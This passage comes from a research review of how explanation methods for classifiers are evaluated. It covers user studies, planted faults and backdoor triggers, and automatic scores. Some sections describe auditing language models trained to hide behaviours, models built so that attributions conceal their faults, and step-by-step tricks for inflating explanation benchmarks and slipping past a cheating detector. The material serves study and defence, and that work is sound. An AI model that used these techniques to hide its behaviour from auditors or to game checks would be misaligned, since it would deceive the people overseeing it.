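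The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
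| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They rejected a model with partly randomised weights and one tested on unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. Heatmaps affected their decisions more when the model had the background fault. Most testers said that the highlights weren't where they expected, but some still recommended the model.

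Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. This seems too harsh for the background fault. With two of the three methods, the median rating was two points lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, and a developer with that much doubt would probably investigate. But all the testers saw heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study how they would have rated the models without them.

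The 2022 paper added a group that saw only predictions. The study's 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale. The researchers warned some of them that the model might rely on spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a concept-based method and one that shows the training images that most influenced a prediction.

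| Shown to participants | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concepts gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. By this standard, SmoothGrad failed at both discovery and confirmation. But compared with predictions alone, it lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point, with or without a warning, and did not lower the sound model's rating. Adebayo and colleagues report a statistically significant effect only for participants without a warning. The one-point drop is some evidence that heatmaps can make people doubt a faulty model, but it is small enough that a busy tester might still approve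 the model.

### A tag that the model ignores

Adebayo and colleagues also measured how similar the heatmaps looked, using an index on which 1 means identical. These are the results for a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, where the model's task was to estimate bone age.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, against an ideal map of the tag (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
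| Sound model on a tagged X-ray, against an ideal map of the tag (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on an X-ray without a tag (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlight the tag when the model relies on it (first row), but they also tend to highlight it when the model doesn't (second row). On dog photographs, the gradient maps of the sound model resembled the ideal map of the tag slightly more than those of the faulty model did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore no evidence of a fault, and a developer who didn't follow up with an experiment could waste time repairing a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on a third cue, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

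The last row is meant to represent discovery, when the developer has no tagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her, but the numbers don't clearly support this. As a rule of thumb, they treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, so for three of the methods the two models' maps looked quite different. But two sound models might differ just as much, and the table doesn't include that comparison.

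In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that these measures are hard to interpret. In their own reconstruction, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row, while perfect heatmaps scored 1. They proposed training a program to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it is faulty. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, trained the program on heatmaps from 140 of them, and tested it on heatmaps from the other 60. The program was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on pictures without the cue, as long as they came from the class that the cue had accompanied in training.

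Heatmaps evidently contain information about a model's faults, though people often can't see it. But Cardozo and colleagues trained their program using dozens of models that had the fault it was looking for. A developer facing an unknown fault has no such examples, so the result shows that finding such a fault might be possible, but not how to do it.

### Ordinary photographs and photographs with the trigger

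A strange-looking heatmap means little unless one knows how much heatmaps vary between sound models. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 sound networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared them with 24 altered networks. For each image, they computed

anomaly = (average distance from the altered network's map to the sound networks' maps) / (average distance between the sound networks' maps).

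A method detected an altered network if the network's average anomaly over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every sound network.

| Alteration | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual training that mostly lowers accuracy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Hidden trigger | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Class number printed on training images | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
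| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected almost all of the networks in the first row, but an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed most of those. The methods missed many of the other networks. Some counts also depend on how one measures the distance between two maps. With a different measure, guided backpropagation detected one of the six networks with a hidden trigger instead of four.

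In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed ordinary photographs with photographs that contained the trigger, and checked whether the maps for those with the trigger were more anomalous. For all the attribution methods, a photograph with the trigger had a higher anomaly score than one without it at least 94% of the time. This includes integrated gradients, which had missed five of the six networks on ordinary photographs and so was nearly useless for discovering the trigger without photographs that contained it. For networks trained without one class, though, most methods were near chance even on photographs of that class.

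Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy. Their fault-free networks were unusually similar to each other, and in half of the networks with a trigger, 30% to 50% of the training data contained the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt therefore argue that failing the tests is strong evidence against a method, although passing them proves little. However, a program made all the comparisons. A developer with only one network, and no fault-free networks to compare it with, would have to judge the attributions by eye.

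### Sixteen tools and an edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. Four were small patches (such as a smiley face), four were visual styles (such as a jellybean texture), and four were everyday objects (such as a fork). Adding a fork could make the classifier label the picture "cicada".

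They tested 16 attribution tools on the patches only, using images that contained the patch. They scored each tool by the correlation between its heatmap and the patch's location, and compared it with an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information about the classifier. Most tools generally failed to beat the edge detector. Five did modestly better on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently.

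The images already contained the trigger, so the tools only had to confirm a fault, which is easier than discovering one, and they had trouble even with that. However, the scoring was strict. A single bright spot on the smiley face would correlate poorly with the whole patch but might be enough for a person to notice the trigger. This wasn't tested, because no people looked at these heatmaps. Denain and Steinhardt interpret an earlier version of the results more favorably, as showing that most methods could roughly locate the trigger.

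Casper and colleagues' more basic objection is that an attribution needs an input to explain. If a developer has no picture that sets off the fault, no heatmap can highlight its cause. They therefore also tested tools that generate images from scratch to provoke a chosen output, and asked 1,000 people to use these images to pick the trigger from eight options. People were right 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine together, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These figures can't be compared directly with the attribution scores, but they show that people can sometimes discover a trigger without any data that contain it.

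### Are planted faults realistic?

A planted fault may not resemble the faults that models pick up by themselves. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from tests with planted faults might not carry over to real debugging. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association, which may make the trigger easier to find than a natural fault. If so, a tool could find planted triggers and still miss natural faults, but it would be unlikely to do better on natural faults than on planted triggers.

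Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. A model learns a natural shortcut from its training data, so a developer who has those data also has examples of the shortcut. For example, the source tag was in a fifth of the horse pictures. Tests that show only clean images remove this advantage. They realistically represent a deliberate attack, or a model supplied without its training data, but they probably underestimate what a developer could find in her own model.

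Despite both complaints, planted faults are hard to replace because only they have a known answer. Researchers can't count the natural faults they miss. For example, nobody could have listed the aeroplane padding as a missed fault until the clustering program revealed it. The sensible remedy is to vary the planted faults, including weak ones and ones that appear in the developer's data.

### Tests on language models

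Researchers have recently extended these tests to models that process language. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as planted cues. They found that particular attention heads, components that pass information between words, pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. They report that their attribution method, which traces these early decisions back to words, detects shortcuts effectively. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) attributes a prediction to the image, the text or the interaction between them, and flags inputs where the division is unusual. At one setting, it flagged every input where a classifier followed a planted shortcut in the image, and none of the inputs without shortcuts.

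Flagging unusual inputs is closer to discovery because the developer doesn't have to know the cue in advance, but some of the inputs she checks must still contain it. Both results also come from the people who created the methods, who tested them on faults they had planted.

Language models can also write their own explanations. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) considers auditors who don't know a backdoor's trigger but can ask the classifier for a reason or a quotation from the text. A quotation looks like a highlight, but the model generates it like any other output, so it can be plausible without being faithful.

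For larger models, researchers run auditing games. They train a model to hide a behaviour, and an investigator, often another AI system, tries to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country. Its investigator did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's outputs, especially those in which other models write varied prompts. Tools that use the model's internals helped in some cases. This result is about interpretability tools in general, but attributions should also be compared with black-box testing, since a developer can always try more inputs instead of studying explanations of a few.

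How researchers plant a behaviour also strongly affects the results of these games. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses the same basic measure, how much better investigators do with the tool than without it, but says it is unclear whether improvements on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

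### Models built to look innocent

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the fault. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes how someone can build a faulty model whose LIME and SHAP attributions do not reveal the fault. A developer who wants to repair her own model has no reason to do this, but a company might do it to pass an inspection.

For an outside auditor, a harmless-looking attribution is poor evidence that a model is sound, even if the method works well on models that weren't built to fool it. A suspicious attribution is more informative, because a company has little to gain from making its model look worse than it is. To test the suspicion, the auditor has to change the inputs and see how the model responds, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. She can do this only if the company lets her run the model on inputs she chooses.

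## How convenient measures shape what explanation research tests

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people to test whether explanations help people notice a faulty model. Computing a deletion score for the same heatmaps requires no participants. Some researchers believe this difference in effort has steered the whole field. Dinu and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field had been "chasing benchmarks of proxy measures". *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) compares this habit to a drunk losing his keys in a park and searching under a streetlight because he can see better there.

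Spelled out, the complaint has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can score attributions without any human participants.
2. Most papers report such scores and don't test whether the explanations help people.
3. The scores don't track how much an explanation helps people.
4. Explanations that don't give each feature a number can't enter the same comparison.
5. Research therefore drifts towards what is easy to score.

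*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 361 papers on explanation methods, published at twelve AI conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found 29 kinds of test that work without a standard user study. Some remove features, some randomise the model, and some measure the size of the explanation. The most popular test, used in about 60 papers, compares the explanation with what people expect it to show, so it measures plausibility. About half as many papers removed or added features one by one, as the deletion and insertion tests do.

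### Three counts of studies with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than 1% of explainable AI papers validate explainability with humans. Moshkovitz and colleagues and Nauta and colleagues found much higher rates.

| Count | Papers | How the researchers identified studies with people | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints from the last decade | searched titles and abstracts for certain phrases, then read the matches | 0.7% |
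| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | had a language model answer questions about each paper | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers from twelve AI conferences, 2014–2020, each introducing a method | read each paper | 22% |

The lowest figure is almost certainly an undercount. Suh and colleagues searched for "human" or "user" closely followed by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". They read the 253 papers this returned, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had tested a method on people. They divided 128 by 18,254, which counts every paper they hadn't read as having no human test. Their list did not include the word "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". It would also have missed a paper that described its participants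 only in the main text.

Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise, but argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. The other two rates are about fifteen and thirty times theirs. Part of that gap may be real, because their search covered all of the sciences and included some papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries. They grant that such papers may not need a user study.

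The middle figure has a different weakness, which is that it relies on a language model's answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. With so small a sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and an error rate of 12% could badly distort a figure of 11%. Still, user studies are relatively easy to recognise in a paper, and the share of papers with one varied only from 9% to 11% across six conference meetings.

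The choice of conferences probably explains more of the fall from 22% to 11% than any decline since 2020. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a language conference. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to small samples of papers from the 2025 meetings of these two, they found user studies in 19% and 20% of them. Neither count covers conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

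Between a tenth and a fifth of explanation papers at the main AI conferences therefore probably include user studies. Fewer measure a benefit to the intended users. Nauta and colleagues found that only 23% of the user studies in their review recruited experts in the relevant field, which is about 5% of all the papers. Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many just asked participants whether the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative.

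### What papers do instead

Automatic scores are much more common than user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues found that 58% of papers included some kind of quantitative evaluation.

A third of the papers in the older review relied only on examples that looked convincing, with no score or user study. From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers with only examples fell, the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, and the share with user studies stayed near 20%. Scores seem to have replaced hand-picked examples more than they replaced user studies, an improvement that critics of convenient measures tend not to mention.

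The second premise also needs a qualification about usefulness. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76% of papers claimed experiments that showed a concrete practical effect, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. Since only 11% had a user study, the researchers or a program must have stood in for users in most of these experiments. The language model recorded only what each paper claimed, not whether the claim was sound. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* is more critical, arguing that many papers, perhaps most, never make clear what task the explanation is for, and that some concentrate on guarantees of faithfulness that may or may not help anyone.

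### Raising a score without changing an explanation

Two experiments have compared automatic scores directly with people's performance. Colin and colleagues found that deletion predicted usefulness poorly, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same for agreement with human annotations. A third line of evidence doesn't involve people. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, asked whether they could raise an explanation's scores without improving the explanation. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.)

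They started with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two scores from the ERASER benchmark. Both compare the model's output for a whole text with its output for a fragment, and fragments are easy to recognise because nobody writes that way. The trick has four steps:

1. Take a trained classifier and an attribution method, and highlight the top 10% of words in every training text.
2. Make two fragments from each text, one with only the highlighted words and one with only the words left over.
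3. Train a second network, the case detector, to tell complete texts from the two sorts of fragment and, for a fragment, to name the class that the classifier had predicted. With two classes, this makes five cases.
4. Put the detector in front of the classifier. If the input is a complete text, pass it on as usual. If it consists of highlighted words, output a probability of 1 for the class. If it consists of leftovers, output 0.

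In the film review from the first section, suppose the highlight is the single word "slow".

| | Original classifier | With the case detector |
|---|---|---|
| P(negative), complete review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(negative), "slow" alone | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| P(negative), review without "slow" | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.70 | −0.10 |

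Both scores are now the best that any highlight could get from a classifier that is 90% confident, though neither the highlight nor the prediction for the review has changed. "Awful" and "terrible" would now get the same two scores as "slow", as would any other words that the detector recognised as a highlight, so the scores no longer give any information about which words the classifier used.

Real detectors make mistakes, but not many. Hsia and colleagues tried the trick on five of the ERASER datasets, and their detectors recognised complete texts 99% of the time. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of highlights taken from attention weights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in the classifier's accuracy on complete reviews. These are the results for a dataset of reading comprehension questions:

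| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.75 |

With the detector, random words scored more than twice as high as any real method did without it. (The published figures for random words are identical on two other datasets, including film reviews, which looks like a copying error. The reading comprehension figures don't have this problem.) Sufficiency generally improved less. On film reviews, the classifier was already 86% confident when it received only the highlighted words, so its confidence could not rise much.

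### Hiding the label in the explanation

The second target was EVAL-X, a set of scores that other researchers had designed to detect a kind of cheating. Some systems first select a few words from a text and then classify the text from those words alone. Such a system could learn to select a full stop when it was going to answer "positive" and a comma when it was going to answer "negative". The selected punctuation would then fully determine the answer without explaining it.

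EVAL-X is a separate model trained to predict the true labels of texts with random words masked. To test an explanation, one gives EVAL-X only the selected words and checks whether it still predicts the right class. If the explanation selects only a full stop, EVAL-X has no information about the film, so its accuracy should fall sharply. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of 10% from the system's ordinary accuracy as a detection.

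Their first way around this is to count words. For each word in the training data, they calculated how much more often it appears in texts with one label than in texts with the other. To explain a prediction, they selected the words in the review most typical of the predicted label. This procedure uses nothing from the classifier except its prediction. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, just enough to avoid detection, and with longer selections it matched the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%.

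The second way is to consult EVAL-X itself and select any word that makes it give the desired answer, and a single word is enough. Someone without access to EVAL-X can train copies of it, because the training method is public. With four copies voting, the explanations passed on both EVAL-X scores once they contained 50 words.

The counting trick is the more worrying of the two. It selects words typical of negative reviews, which readers expect to see highlighted, so the explanation would look plausible even if the classifier had relied on something else. It would also score highly, because EVAL-X measures whether the selected words go with the label in the data, not whether the model used them.

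### How far the scores can be trusted

Hsia and colleagues reject the objection that their tricks are unfair. They argue that people are meant to optimise benchmarks, and that optimising a good one produces real progress. For example, researchers could not have lowered the error on ImageNet, the standard image classification test, without making better image classifiers. But using a case detector to maximise comprehensiveness does not make an explanation better.

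This result shows that the scores are unsafe as targets, but not whether they are informative when nobody is trying to inflate them. Hsia and colleagues did not find that anyone had inflated a published score, and they note that a detector might fail if the fragments looked like natural text. They also tested only language models and had no human participants.

So the third premise is stronger than the evidence supports. In the few cases researchers have checked, popular scores predicted people's performance poorly. But correctness, which faithfulness scores are meant to measure, does seem to matter. Baer and colleagues found that people learned much less from highlights that were only 70% correct than from fully correct ones. A better measure of correctness might well predict usefulness to some extent. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) makes the more careful claim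 that the usual measures "may or may not be relevant" to any real task.

### Whether other explanations can compete

The fourth premise is false as stated. For each of their 29 tests, Nauta and colleagues list the kinds of explanation that papers mainly used it to evaluate. Explanations that score each feature are listed for 20 tests, but written explanations are also listed for ten, as are prototypes, which explain a prediction with representative examples. One can test a written explanation, for instance, by giving it to the model in place of the input and checking whether the model makes the same decision. Counterfactual explanations have their own measures, such as how much of the input must change.

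The premise holds in a narrower form, because some tests have been used only on certain kinds of explanation. Two tests remove features and compare the result with the features' weights or the order of those weights, and papers used these tests only on feature scores and heatmaps. Ten of the 29 tests appear only with feature scores, heatmaps or highlights. This is partly because feature scores were the most common kind of explanation in the review, so more tests were tried on them. But a researcher with a new kind of explanation would find fewer ready-made comparisons, and comparisons are expected. In the newer survey, 74% of papers compared their work with existing methods.

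Choosing an automatic score tends to limit a comparison to one kind of explanation. Experiments with people don't have this limitation. Hase and Bansal could compare LIME with rules, prototypes and series of edits, because people can try to predict a model's output after seeing any of these explanations.

### Where researchers went

Researchers have largely moved away from feature attribution, which they would not have done if ease of scoring decided what they study. In the figures below, from Moshkovitz and colleagues, concept-based work includes sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network's internal parts compute its output.

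| Main topic | Machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 8% | 27% |
| Feature attribution and saliency maps | 18% | 23% | 9% |

Feature scores and heatmaps were the leading kinds of explanation in 2014–2020, but research has clearly shifted since then. Mechanistic interpretability grew at all three machine learning conferences from one year to the next, for example from 20% to 30% at ICLR. Feature attribution fell from 18% to 11% at NeurIPS and stayed about level at the other two. A paper can belong to more than one topic, as many on sparse autoencoders probably do. Most practitioners in a survey by the same researchers still used attributions.

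This is strong evidence against the broadest form of the conclusion, that convenient scores kept researchers working on attributions. The scores may still have influenced how researchers test whatever they work on, which the same survey lets us roughly check. Feature attribution was the main topic of 18% of the papers, and 56% of all papers claimed a faithfulness test. Even if every attribution paper claimed one, so did nearly half of the papers on other topics. By similar reasoning, at most 13% of the papers on other topics had a user study. Researchers either brought the habit of testing without people to their new fields or found it already established there.

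### Automatic scores for newer methods

In a recent paper, Xie and Al-Moubayed studied features inside GPT-2 that came from a sparse autoencoder. Changing these features inside the network tests faithfulness more directly than deleting words does, but it still doesn't involve readers.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) concerns AI systems that do interpretability research, working out which parts of a network perform a task and what each part does. It describes human judgement as a bottleneck and looks for a way to do without it. The test is whether the system reproduces the explanations that researchers gave in six published studies. People supply only the answer key, much as annotators did for the older language benchmarks. A similar objection applies, because a system could lose points for correctly noticing something the researchers had missed.

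Some newer work uses a language model in place of a human reader. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) tries to describe in words what a model's training rewarded. It checks whether a description is understandable by having a language model use it to score responses. The study also had 15 people do a similar task, and across 400 judgements their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with the model's, which means the model's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's. This correlation is modest, but reporting it is better practice than assuming the substitute works.

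Some researchers in the newer fields also advocate testing explanations with people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, recommends two experiments similar to those used in attribution research. In one, people see explanations of a model's components and predict its behaviour on new inputs. In the other, they look for the cause of an error, with and without explanations, and the researcher records their accuracy and speed. The review warns that such studies are usually expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in other fields, or the reverse.

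Convenience therefore seems to affect which tests researchers choose more than which explanations they choose. Convenience favours anything a computer can measure by itself, and attributions happened to be an early and easy case.

### The case for cheap scores

The main defence of automatic scores is that they screen out bad methods before anybody pays for an experiment with people. Suppose four of 20 new attribution methods would help people. If an automatic score passes three of those four and four of the other 16, researchers need to test only seven methods with people, and three of the seven will help.

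Nauta and colleagues collect further arguments from the literature. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could look at. Testing on users too early can lead researchers to drop a promising idea or pursue a poor one. Participants tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which disadvantages accurate but surprising ones. Critics also object that online platforms pay participants badly, and that results from user studies are rarely replicable or even comparable.

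Some people who want more user studies share the last complaint. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) argue that current studies are poorly designed, hard to reproduce and seldom reflect real users or applications. A study with three friendly experts, or one that asks people whether they like an explanation, may be worse evidence than a well-made automatic test. Yet Pičulin and colleagues conclude that the field should run better studies and rely less on evaluation without users, because explanations are meant to meet people's needs. The flaws in current studies don't show that a deletion score measures what a good user study would measure.

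The argument for using a score to weed out methods assumes that the score is related to usefulness, which is in doubt. If the score in the example were unrelated to usefulness, the seven that passed would include only one or two of the four good methods, and the researchers would have discarded the other good ones. Checks that catch outright failures, such as randomising the model's weights, are easier to justify because failing one can rule out an attribution without a user study, whereas a low ranking by comprehensiveness cannot.

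The defence also assumes a second stage, in which methods that pass the first are tested with people. About a tenth of explanation papers at machine learning conferences include user studies, so most methods never reach that stage. One group can build a method and another can test it. But someone has to do the testing, and 77% of explanation papers at those conferences mainly proposed something new.

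### Replies to the critics

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put less effort into new methods and more into deciding what explanations are for and how to tell whether they work. They argue that researchers often optimise scores such as faithfulness "in a vacuum", without checking whether the scores are related to usefulness.

One objection to building foundations for explanation research is that the field is too young. On this view, many existing methods are broken, so it would be better to drop them and try others than to waste effort on theory built on them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests that would also apply to future methods, not theorems about today's methods. This is convincing, because one can't tell that a method is broken without a standard to judge it by.

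Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. They reply that basic principles will eventually bring larger and more lasting advances. That may be true, but they offer no evidence for this prediction. In their own survey, most practitioners said that explanations had helped. This gives the objection some support, though it can't show that the explanations actually helped.

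One objection is that explanation research might develop as deep learning did, with working methods first and theory later. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in measurably better predictions, and that explanation research has none. A field can do without theory while it has a score that rises only when the technology improves. The work of Hsia and colleagues supports this answer, because it shows that comprehensiveness can rise while the explanations stay the same.

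Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep automatic scores, but they propose that researchers treat each one as a hypothesis about a particular task and check it against the performance of people doing that task. A score that passed would take little effort to use afterwards, and the argument for using it to weed out bad methods would hold for that task.

### What researchers have said about their reasons

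The surveys show what researchers do, but much less about why. Dinu and colleagues openly guessed that the pursuit of benchmarks was "perhaps to justify more funding". Moshkovitz and colleagues mention that machine learning researchers may avoid user studies because such studies are slow and expensive, but label this as anecdotal. The best direct evidence comes from individual papers. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues gave saving time and money as one reason for leaving people out, alongside their scientific reason.

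Moshkovitz and colleagues asked practitioners how they had checked their explanations, but not why they hadn't used other methods. Few had used quantitative measures, and the researchers concluded that practitioners ignore such measures because nobody has proved them relevant. But the respondents may not have known that the measures existed.

Cost alone can't explain why explanation researchers run fewer studies with people than researchers in human-computer interaction, who also have to find and pay participants. Training and the expectations of conference reviewers probably matter too. Someone who has spent years programming benchmarks will find it easier to add another benchmark than to run an experiment with 200 participants, regardless of cost.

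## How to design a test that could show an attribution is useful

A test can support the claim that an attribution is useful only if it could also have gone against that claim. Suppose a travel website wants to know whether its moderators would catch more fake hotel reviews if a classifier's predictions came with highlighted words. A good test would take six steps:

1. Name the users, the task and the claim.
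2. Decide which result would refute the claim.
3. Choose the control groups.
4. Estimate the largest gain that any explanation could bring.
5. Discard unpromising methods with cheap tests.
6. Run the study with people.

AIhub describes a similar workflow. Researchers work with experts in the field to define a concrete use, then choose explanation methods and baselines without explanations. They start with tests that need few resources but give noisy results, then run a study with real users.

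### A claim that could fail

The claim "highlights help moderators" is too vague to refute, because it would count as true if moderators were more accurate, worked faster or just liked the highlights. A better claim is that moderators who see the prediction with the ten words with the largest SHAP values highlighted are at least five percentage points more accurate than moderators who see the same prediction with ten random words highlighted. The website should set the five-point threshold by weighing the value of catching a fake against the time moderators spend reading highlights.

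The website can reject this claim if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below five points. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute the claim, because small studies often miss real gains.

Other uses need other measures. A test of finding faults can count detections and false alarms, while a test of learning how the model behaves can count correct predictions of its output.

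### Four groups of moderators

In an invented study, the website randomly assigns moderators to four groups that all judge the same reviews.

| What moderators see | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Review alone | 70% | |
| Review and prediction | 78% | 8 points |
| Review, prediction and random highlights | 80% | 2 points |
| Review, prediction and real highlights | 80% | 0 points |

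Accuracy rises by ten points between the first row and the last. Eight of those points come from the prediction and two from showing highlights, regardless of which words they mark. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows could credit all ten points to explainable AI. Without the random highlights, which serve as a placebo, two points would have appeared to come from SHAP.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the classifier raised people's accuracy by 10 points compared with no explanation (95% interval 7 to 13). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the choice of words made any difference.

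The placebo highlights have to look like SHAP's. If the random highlights fall on "the" and "of" while SHAP picks "luxurious" and "husband", moderators will soon ignore the random ones, and SHAP will seem better than it is. The website could match the two sets for length and word type, or take the placebo highlights from a classifier trained on shuffled labels.

A good test also includes a comparison with useful information that doesn't explain the model. AIhub describes a project on matching papers to peer reviewers. In a simplified version of the task, people made worse decisions with highlights from popular explanation methods than with the model's score alone. Highlighting similar phrases in the two documents, regardless of what the model had used, led to better decisions than either. If something this simple helped moderators more than SHAP did, the website should use it, even if SHAP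 beat the placebo.

### The most an explanation could add

Some tasks leave little room for improvement, and it is cheaper to find this out before recruiting anyone. Guo and colleagues measure the room by imagining an ideal decision-maker. This agent knows how often each piece of information goes with each true state of the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If u(a, s) is the payoff of action a when the truth is s, the agent's average payoff with information V is

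R(V) = E over v of [max over a of E[u(a, s) | v]].

With no information about the individual case, the agent has to take the same action every time, and gets

R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)].

The difference R(V) − R(∅) is the value of the information.

In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. The payoff of a biopsy is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and the payoff of leaving the patient alone is 0.5 either way. Suppose 30% of patients are ill. The average payoff is 0.3 if the doctor orders a biopsy for everybody and 0.5 if the doctor orders none, so R(∅) is 0.5. Suppose also that a scan looks suspicious in 40% of patients, 60% of whom are ill, and clear in the rest, 10% of whom are ill. The ideal doctor orders biopsies only after suspicious scans and gets an average payoff of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. Using the scan perfectly therefore adds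 0.04. An explanation that only helps doctors use the scan can't raise an ideal doctor's average payoff above 0.54. With real hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimated that using the available information perfectly would add about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without information.

An ideal decision-maker, which draws every possible conclusion from the information it has, learns nothing from an attribution if it already has the input and the prediction, because the attribution is computed from them. For the same reason, it doesn't need the prediction if it has the model's whole input. Anyone who expects an attribution to help people assumes that people don't extract everything they could from the input. The attribution might make part of that information easier to use.

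Guo and colleagues therefore define three values. X is the input, and A is the decisions people make without the explanation. In the invented study, suppose half the reviews are fake and the ideal decision-maker would be right 90% of the time.

| Value | Definition | In the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | 90 − 50 = 40 points |
| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | 90 − 78 = 12 points |
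| Behavioural | people's payoff with the explanation − their payoff without it | 80 − 78 = 2 points |

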